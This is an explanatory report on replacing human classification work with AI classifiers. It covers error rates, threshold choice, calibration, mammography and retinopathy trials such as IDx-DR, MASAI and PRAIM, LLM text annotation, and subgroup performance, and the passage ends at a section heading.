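# Replacing Human Classification Work with AI: Accuracy, Oversight and Accountability

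## What classification work is and how machines do it

Classification means assigning a case to one of a fixed set of categories. A radiologist classifies when she records a mammogram as normal or suspicious. So does a moderator who checks a post against a platform's rules, a claims examiner who marks a bill payable or unpayable, and a recruiter who sorts applications into those worth an interview and the rest. A classifier is a system that does this, usually by giving each case a score.

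Classifiers now do some of these tasks about as well as people, and much faster. Organisations have responded by cutting back human review and, in a few settings, removing it. Whether they should do so depends on accuracy, but also on which cases still reach a person, what the person adds, how anyone would notice that the system had gone wrong, and who answers for its mistakes.

Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* describes automation as moving a task from a person to technology, and gives lending as an example. A banker who knew the applicant used to decide whether to grant a loan, but many banks now use a credit score and a cutoff. This makes decisions faster and more consistent, but the banker is no longer free to lend to a promising applicant who fails the formal test. Brookings notes that, in practice, this freedom often benefited the well connected.

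### Category, decision and effect

The category a case receives, the decision an organisation bases on it, and the effect of that decision on a person are easy to confuse. Four ordinary cases show how they differ.

| Case | Category | Decision that may follow | Effect on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | Suspicious or normal | Recall for more tests, or send the all-clear | Worry and perhaps a needless biopsy; or late treatment of a missed cancer |
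| Social media post | Breaks a rule or does not | Remove it, limit its reach or leave it up | The author loses a post or an account; or the target of abuse goes on seeing it |
| Insurance claim | Payable or unpayable | Pay, refuse or ask for more records | The patient gets treatment, pays for it or goes without |
| Job application | Meets the criteria or does not | Interview or reject | A chance of work, or a rejection that may come without reasons |

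The same category can lead to very different decisions. A fraud flag from the same classifier might open a quiet inquiry at one agency and suspend a family's payments at another. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* (2026), a review of classification in public services, describes a classifier as "not a complete decision procedure". Officials still have to choose what it should look for, who receives its output and what the consequences are. Some products are designed to combine a category with an instruction. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, gives one of two results, which the American College of Physicians (ACP) set out in *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018): disease detected, refer to an eye specialist; or negative, rescreen in 12 months.

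Few jobs consist only of classification. Radiologists also perform biopsies and talk to patients, and recruiters conduct interviews. But much skilled and clerical work includes a sorting step, often the one with the largest volume. Hospitals rank patients by risk, welfare agencies screen claims, border agencies route applications and banks check transactions. Exam marking, customs inspection and the coding of medical bills also involve classification.

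### From a case to a score to an answer

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. A developer collects past cases and their labels, such as scans with biopsy results or posts with moderators' verdicts. Training software then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its scores for those cases match the labels as closely as possible, and the developer tests the classifier on cases kept out of the training. For each new case, the classifier computes a score from its pixels, words or data fields.

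To turn a score into a classification, the system compares it with a threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the rule in its simplest form: a case that scores at or above the threshold is positive, meaning it goes into the category of concern, and any other case is negative. The scores of the two groups overlap. In breast screening, for example, some healthy breasts look odd on a scan and some cancers are faint, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more of the true cases but also flags more of the others, and raising it does the reverse.

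A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, which may not measure what the organisation wants to know. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* describes a health system that used past cost as its label for medical need. Cost partly reflected unequal access to care, so patients who had struggled to get treatment could look healthier than they were. Such a classifier may predict cost very accurately and still lead the health system to help the wrong people.

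Large language models can also classify cases. The operator gives the model a case and a written policy, such as a platform's harassment rules or an insurer's coverage criteria, and asks which category applies. Because the model has learned from a huge body of general text, it can apply a category without labelled examples. To change the policy, the operator edits the text, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labels and more training. The model can also write out a reason for its answer, though the reason may not describe how the model actually arrived at it. To get a score, the operator can use the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears.

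The operator still needs labelled cases to tell how often the model is right. Vague policies also become a bigger problem. Experienced reviewers tend to share an unwritten understanding of a phrase like "medically necessary", but a model that has only the written text has to interpret it using whatever it learned elsewhere.

### Counting the mistakes

Evaluators measure a classifier by comparing its answers with a reference standard, which is whatever they take as the right answer, such as a biopsy, a panel of experts or a later audit. Each case then has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a case correctly flagged, and a false positive is one wrongly flagged. A true negative is a case correctly passed, and a false negative is one wrongly passed. Sensitivity and specificity summarise these outcomes. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the classifier flags, and specificity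 is the share of cases without the condition that it passes.

Suppose 10,000 cases come in and 1% of them have the condition. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Condition present (100 cases) | Condition absent (9,900 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 495 false positives |
| Passed | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives |

The system flags 585 cases, and 90 of those flags, or about 15%, are correct. Of the 9,415 cases it passes, only 10 are wrong. The same classifier would therefore seem poor to someone reviewing its flags and excellent to someone auditing the cases it passed.

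So few of the flags are correct because the condition is rare. If 10% of the cases had it, the same classifier would raise 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, and two flags in three would be right. Rarity also makes overall accuracy a bad guide. The classifier in the table is right on about 95% of cases, while a system that passed every case without looking would be right on 99%. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that standard training methods will often produce such a system when positives are as rare as 1% of the data.

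### Where to put the threshold

The two kinds of mistake are seldom equally serious. In Ling and Sheng's examples, missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, and letting a bomb onto a plane is worse than searching an innocent passenger. If an organisation can put a number on the harm from each mistake, it can work out the threshold with a short calculation.

Let p be the probability that a case has the condition, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct answers cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing the case has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

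p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a case is a 50% chance that it is harmful. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, so a case with a 95% chance of being harmless is still worth flagging. A sensible threshold can therefore produce many false positives.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) uses card payments to show why a bank may do well to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's figures, refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest customer costs it $20 by annoying them. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraud and earns 2% if it approves an honest payment. For a $1,000 payment, a wrong refusal leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving the payment would have, and a wrong approval leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing would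 have. The bank should therefore refuse once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%. For a $50 payment, the same calculation gives a threshold of 23%.

The threshold is easy to calculate once somebody has decided how bad each kind of error is, but that decision is harder because the harm need not be financial and often falls on different people. An insurer loses money when it wrongly pays a claim, while the patient bears much of the harm when it wrongly refuses one. An insurer that counted only its own losses would set a threshold that the patient would not have chosen. For this reason, *From Prediction to Public Accountability* asks public bodies to record why they chose a threshold and which alternatives they considered.

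The rule also assumes that the score is a true probability. A classifier is calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% have the condition. According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025), many classifiers are not calibrated, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. If higher scores still correspond to higher true rates, the operator can either correct the scores or adjust the threshold, and both give the same decisions. The paper also identifies a problem that neither method fixes. A score of 80% may be right on average for a group in which some people's real chance is 65% and others' is 95%. With a threshold of 70%, the system would flag everyone in the group, including the people at 65%, whom it should pass.

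### Speed and volume

Accurate classifiers make it possible to replace human reviewers, but the pressure to do so comes largely from the number of cases. At 30 seconds a case, reviewing a million cases a day takes about 8,330 hours. That requires about 1,040 full-time reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks, or about 1,460 if each works five days a week. Having a second person review every case doubles the number. A classifier can handle the same volume if it runs on more computers.

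People who do classification work spend much of their effort on cases where nothing is wrong. Breast screening programmes have each mammogram read twice, although about 97% are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells software for reading mammograms.

Speed can also change who gets an answer. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Many of those who don't would go unexamined without a machine in their family doctor's office that gives its result during the visit, so comparing the machine only with a specialist understates its value.

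The savings are largest when people look only at what the machine has flagged. At a million cases a day, the classifier in the table above would flag 58,500, and about 61 reviewers could check them all, instead of the 1,040 needed to check every case. Nobody would look at the 1,000 true cases it missed each day. Those misses might well have something in common, because different reviewers miss different kinds of cases, whereas a single classifier that fails on one kind fails on it everywhere. Such repeated mistakes are called correlated errors.

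### Degrees of substitution

Organisations rarely go from human reading to machine reading in one step. In medical imaging, according to Vara, the tools sold since the early 2000s only marked regions of the image for the radiologist to look at. They did not rate how suspicious each region was, and they marked far too many. The products that followed about a decade ago suggest an answer by giving each marked finding a level of suspicion or a type. With both kinds of tool, a radiologist reads every scan and gives the verdict.

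The machine can instead act as a second reader. In programmes where two radiologists read each scan independently, the software replaces one of them. Vara has European approval for this use. One radiologist still reads every scan, but no longer has a colleague's independent reading as a check.

Triage means using the machine's score to decide which cases people see and how many people see each. It may only flag urgent cases. Dave Muoio reported in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that Viz.AI's stroke software, which US regulators authorised a few months before IDx-DR, highlights CT images that may need a closer look. Triage can also send low-scoring cases to one reader and high-scoring ones to two.

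In autonomous classification, the machine's answer on a case is final and no person looks at the case first. A system can be autonomous for only some cases, deciding the clear ones and passing the rest to a person, which is known as deferral. For example, the breast-screening certificate that The Next Web described in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* covers only scans that the software classes as clearly normal. Autonomous classification can therefore overlap with triage. If no reader sees the lowest-scoring group, the triage system is an autonomous classifier for that group, even if its operator doesn't call it one.

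The official description can also mislead. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* uses the term "de facto automation" for cases where an official keeps the formal power to decide but routinely accepts the machine's answer, because time is short or nothing on the screen suggests a different one. It recommends that auditors examine practice by checking how often staff override the system, how long they spend on a case, and whether they can get the evidence they would need to disagree.

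### From Meehl to IDx-DR

Formulas beat experts at prediction long before computers could read an image. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

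In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula matched or beat the clinicians in essentially all of them. This upset many clinicians and prompted decades of further tests. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, where "clearly" meant a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. Another 64 were about even, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in 8. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that the formula was about 10% more accurate on average and that experience made no consistent difference to the result. Meehl was a party to this dispute, but the main known bias in the studies favored the clinicians, who in most of them had all the information that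 went into the formula and more.

These formulas replaced human judgment in weighing facts, but people still had to gather the facts. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a 30-item scale predicted outcomes far better than the psychiatric staff did, but many of the items were impressions someone had formed by examining the patient. An image classifier also takes over the task of examining the image.

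IDx-DR was the first such system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to work without a clinician reading the images, a decision it announced in April 2018. The evidence came from the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom worked for the maker. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing staff at those sites took the photographs after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider and better images, and a specialist reading centre graded them.

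Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% fixed in advance. None of the 25 patients it missed had the most advanced retinopathy. About 73% of the flags were right, compared with 15% in the worked example, mainly because almost a quarter of these participants had more than mild disease. At the same error rates, in a population where 5% had it, about 30% of the flags would be right.

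The system works autonomously only within narrow limits. The FDA authorised it for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients it flags are referred to a specialist, who can correct a mistaken result. A negative result gets no such check, and the patient may not have another examination for a year. Sensitivity was therefore the trial's measure of safety. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* lists the product under its present name, LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's count that it has since spread to more than 1,000 clinics.

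Its results elsewhere have been weaker. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. The software graded only 63.4% of patients; for the rest, staff could not get a usable picture or the software rejected the one they took. Compared with an ophthalmologist's examination, it rated the disease too severe in 41.0% of the graded patients and too mild in 4.8%. Conditions were harder than in the American trial because the German team did not retake poor pictures or use drops to widen pupils, as the American staff did for about a quarter of patients. The study also used a four-step scale, so some of the overestimates, such as mild disease reported where there was none, would not have led to a referral under the American rule. The missing grades are harder to discount, because those patients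 would still have needed a person to examine their eyes.

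## Testing whether a machine classifies as well as a person

The American trial of IDx-DR measured the software against targets set in advance. It did not test people alongside the software, so it could not show whether a person would have done better on the same patients. Most claims about replacing people need that comparison, and its result depends on which people the researchers choose. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, varying with their experience and the type of disease. A machine that caught 80% of cases would detect far more than some radiologists and far fewer than others.

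"As good as a radiologist" usually means as good as an average one. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on mammograms from nine earlier studies. The system beat the typical reader, but roughly four in ten did as well or better, and a clinic that used it to replace one of the better ones would lose accuracy. Beating the best reader is a stricter standard, but it is hard to test because the top scorer in a large group, judged on a limited set of cases, probably owes part of that score to luck.

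However, more than one person often reads a patient's scan. Where two people read each mammogram, a further discussion, called arbitration or a consensus meeting, settles the doubtful cases. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that a second reader finds an additional 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women screened. A machine could therefore beat a single radiologist and still be worse than the existing procedure, so a screening programme needs to compare the entire procedure that uses the machine with the existing one.

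### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | What researchers do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test on stored cases | Run the machine on old cases whose outcomes they know | How people would act on its answers |
| Reader study | Ask recruited readers to classify selected cases, often with and without the machine | Whether they would read the same way at work |
| Prospective comparison | Follow live cases handled with the machine and without it | Whether the two sets of cases were alike to begin with |
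| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which procedure each case goes through | Whether the result holds elsewhere or with another product |

A machine can be tested cheaply on large numbers of stored cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on the scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. The team, which included Google staff, had decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to five percentage points on either measure. The system also found 54% of the invasive cancers, against 46% for the full human procedure.

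These sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening three years later. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the first scan. When the researchers counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the machine's sensitivity rose to 91.3% with the same software and images.

The narrower count also favours the human readers. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) report that two human readers together caught 100% of screen-detected cancers before arbitration. That result was almost guaranteed, because a cancer enters that group only if a reader flagged it, and the machine can at best match it. A long follow-up removes this advantage, so the low figures are more informative.

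Even with a long follow-up, a correct flag on a stored scan may be of little use. Google's system flagged 25.0% of the women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds, but it marked the actual lesion in only 58.1% of those cases. A radiologist who looked at the wrong spot and saw nothing might well have sent the woman home. A classifier that is accurate on old data can also be less accurate in a new setting. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a hospital model for predicting sepsis that was already in use when outside researchers tested it and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would get 0.5.

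Kelly and colleagues also ran their system on 9,266 live cases, hiding its answers from the clinic. It ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98. But the team had set the threshold on scans from about 2016, and it was now far too low. The machine flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Raising the threshold reduced the machine's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The high AUC on stored cases had not revealed the problem because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

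In a reader study, the machine and the human readers can assess the same cases, so differences between cases don't distort the comparison. But the conditions are artificial, because no patient's treatment depends on the answer and the set usually contains far more disease than a normal day's work. *ESR Essentials* reports that in reader studies of digital mammography the machines had a pooled AUC of 0.87 and the human readers 0.81, but that the two performed similarly when researchers compared the machines with radiologists' original screening decisions. Some of the machines' advantage in reader studies may therefore come from people reading less well under test conditions.

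Warren and colleagues came closer to real practice. For 50,000 women from two London screening centres, they replaced the second reader's original decision with the machine's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. Before arbitration, the human and machine together had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, against 15.4% for two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators had overruled most of the machine's early finds, sometimes with good reason, since the machine had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position the researchers knew. The complete procedure with the machine was non-inferior to the one without it, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0%, a much smaller gain than a test on stored cases alone would have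 suggested.

Live use can answer questions that stored cases can't, such as whether a woman flagged only by the machine has cancer, because the clinic can recall her for tests. In some prospective studies, every scan goes through both procedures. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes two such studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to a single reader found 4–5% more cancers than double reading. But if a clinic acts on both sets of results, researchers can't tell which procedure would have left more cancers to surface later. To find out, they need separate groups of patients that differ only in how their scans are read, and randomisation is the most reliable way to create them.

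### MASAI: the randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, is the strongest study of this kind so far. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. For half of them, two radiologists read the mammograms, as is usual. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

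The software also helped radiologists read the scans. They saw its score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas after first looking for themselves. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. They knew which group they were reading, but the women did not know which group they were in.

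The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and a programme that misses more cancers should see more of them. Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson published this result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines it with counts from Hernström and colleagues and the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

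| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

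Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised almost no more false alarms.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. In this design, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new procedure may be, and it passes if the data rule out anything worse. The MASAI team allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The procedure passed because 1.18 is below 1.20.

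A screening programme can conclude from this that AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise interval cancers by more than a fifth, but not that it reduces them. Lund University's announcement of "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" matches the counts, but a gap of 82 against 93 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the reduction as non-significant. The same caution applies to the smaller numbers of large and aggressive interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

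The 20% margin was also a value judgment. Lång and colleagues say they considered both interval cancers and reading workload when they set it. A 20% rise from the control group's rate would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Someone who cared less about radiologists' time might have insisted on a smaller margin, which would have required a larger trial.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

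Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of the difference may be chance. Doctors probably found some of these cancers earlier than they would have without AI. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. However, the largest rise among the invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured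 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

A radiologist still read every image in MASAI. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The radiologists also often disagreed with the software. It gave 7.2% of examinations the top score of 10, but only 2.1% of the women in the AI group were recalled. Among the examinations it rated as extra high risk, 38.9% led to a recall. Recalling everyone who scored 10 would have more than tripled the number of women called back. The radiologists and software achieved the 98.5% specificity together.

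The trial also does not show which part of the arrangement helped. The radiologists saw both the marks on the image and the risk score, and Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence them. They hoped readers would be slower to recall women with low scores and more watchful with those who had high scores. The gain might have been smaller if the software had only sorted the scans.

The MASAI result may not hold in other settings. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also used an older version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*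 compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

### PRAIM: a large study without randomisation

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times the size of MASAI and closer to everyday practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. The software tagged clearly normal scans as normal. If a radiologist passed a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted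 the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every scan. As The Next Web pointed out, PRAIM did not test letting the software clear normal scans on its own, a use for which Vara has since received approval.

The reported detection rates were 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it.

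These figures are adjusted. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They had practical reasons; for example, the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function. Switching in this way sent easy cases to the AI group and difficult ones to the control group. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to abandon their original analysis plan.

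Instead, they estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, based on the radiologists involved and the software's tag. They then gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. The adjustment changed the results considerably. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 against 38.4. Several checks support the adjusted result, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none. Even so, a statistical model can correct only for the differences the researchers thought of, and randomisation would have made most of this work unnecessary.

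PRAIM's results for the alert depend less on how the groups were formed. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. The software also tagged as normal 20 examinations in which radiologists found cancer. In situ cancers made up a larger share of the gain in PRAIM than in MASAI. They accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger worry in PRAIM, and the study did not yet have interval cancer rates that might have eased it.

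The contrast between designs extends beyond these two studies. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled three randomised or paired trials and found 13% more cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. Five non-randomised studies showed a gain of 22%, estimated much more precisely. The reviewers warn that uncontrolled differences between groups would produce this pattern. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 prospective and retrospective studies up to 2024 and found no gain in detection (risk ratio 1.01). On present evidence, it is safer to expect AI support to save reading time without reducing cancer detection than to count on a 29% increase in detection.

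Performance also varies widely from place to place. Ciurescu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.89 for the software working alone, but estimate that a new study could find anything from 0.73 to 0.96. In November 2026, England began a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

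### Text, where there is no biopsy

A biopsy can show that a radiologist and a machine were both wrong. No comparable test exists for a post that may be hate speech, or for much of the other text that organisations sort, so the reference standard has to come from people.

The claim that language models label text better than humans became popular in 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than workers hired online, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Accuracy was measured against labels from trained annotators, so the study showed that ChatGPT agreed with trained annotators more often than the online workers did. It could not show that ChatGPT was more accurate than the trained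 annotators, because the study counted their labels as correct.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a fairer test. At least three people label the same sample of cases. The researchers then set one person aside and check whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. They repeat this for each person, and the model passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons. Because human labels cost more, the model can do slightly worse than a person and still win, much as MASAI allowed for some extra interval cancers. Across ten datasets and six models, the results depended on the task, the model and the prompt. Those models are now out of date, but an organisation could run the same test on a current one with its own staff and cases.

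A model can agree with people and still be wrong, and this matters most where experts disagree. Suppose three moderators label 1,000 posts, and the majority label counts as correct. They are unanimous on 700 posts and split two to one on the other 300. A model that matched every majority label would score 100%, while the moderators would average 90%, because one of them is outvoted on each split post. The model would look better than a typical moderator, but only because it sided with the majority on posts they disagreed about.

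In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers with individual annotators' settled opinions, after allowing for people's inconsistency, rather than with a single combined label. For detecting toxic comments, this lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. Much of the apparent accuracy had come from treating the combined label as correct even when annotators disagreed.

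The labels can also change with what the labellers know. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they had been told that it was probably written in African American English. Classifiers trained on the usual labels, made without that information, flagged tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Testing the classifiers against labels of the same kind would not have exposed the error, because those labels contained it too. Similarly, an organisation that tests a moderation system against its own reviewers' decisions can learn whether the system applies the policy as they do, but not whether the reviewers apply it well.

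Clearer rules and better training reduce disagreements between labellers that come from carelessness or vague wording. Other disagreements are about what the rule ought to forbid, and for those the organisation has to choose whose judgement the classifier should follow. It can at least keep each labeller's labels, so that anyone reading the accuracy figure can see how often the labellers agreed.

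### Averages and subgroups

A machine can perform better than a person on average and still perform worse for some groups. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cancers, 50 are in women from one group. A radiologist finds 75% of cancers in every group. The machine finds 82% of the other 950 but only 40% of these 50. It finds 799 cancers in total and the radiologist finds 750, but in the smaller group the machine finds 20 and the radiologist finds 37 or 38.

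In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system did worse on scans from a newer model of scanner. It recalled 6.5% of women overall, a percentage point more than the first human reader, but 10.9% of the 4,692 women scanned with the newer model. These women made up only 4% of the sample, so they hardly affected the average. The researchers later named the introduction of that scanner as one likely reason the system flagged so many women in the live run.

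The average also hid one of the machine's strengths. Among women attending for the first time, it recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers. Human readers normally compare a scan with earlier ones, but these women had none, and the machine uses only the current images. Among women who had attended before, the machine found more cancers than the human readers but also recalled more women. A programme could reasonably decide to use it for only one of these groups.

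Kelly and colleagues report no systematic disparities by ethnicity, age or deprivation, but some groups were too small for the study to detect one. The mixed-ethnicity group included 1,132 women and only 21 cancers. In that group, the machine's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. The researchers estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. In the companion study by Warren and colleagues, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

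MASAI was large enough to examine some subgroups, and the gain in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density. It did not extend to in situ cancers, for which Allegretto reports a sensitivity of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. AI-supported reading also found fewer invasive lobular cancers at screening (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference may be due to chance, but a smaller Spanish study found the same pattern. The trial could not compare results by ethnicity because Swedish clinics do not routinely record it.

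## Dividing cases between the machine and people

A classifier that does better than people on some cases and worse on others, as Google's mammography system did, can be a poor replacement for a whole job but a good one for part of it. Classifiers therefore usually replace only part of the work, and the results depend heavily on the rule that divides the cases.

The machine usually scores every case first, and the operator has set two thresholds for the score. If the score is below the lower threshold, the machine classifies the case as no concern and closes it. If the score is above the upper one, the machine classifies the case as a concern or sends it for further checks. Cases in between go to a person. Some organisations use only one threshold, and others have a person review every case and vary only the number of reviewers. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in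 screen-reading* describes a version for breast screening in which software sorts scans into low and high risk before anyone reads them, then replaces one of the two radiologists for some scans.

### Chow's rule

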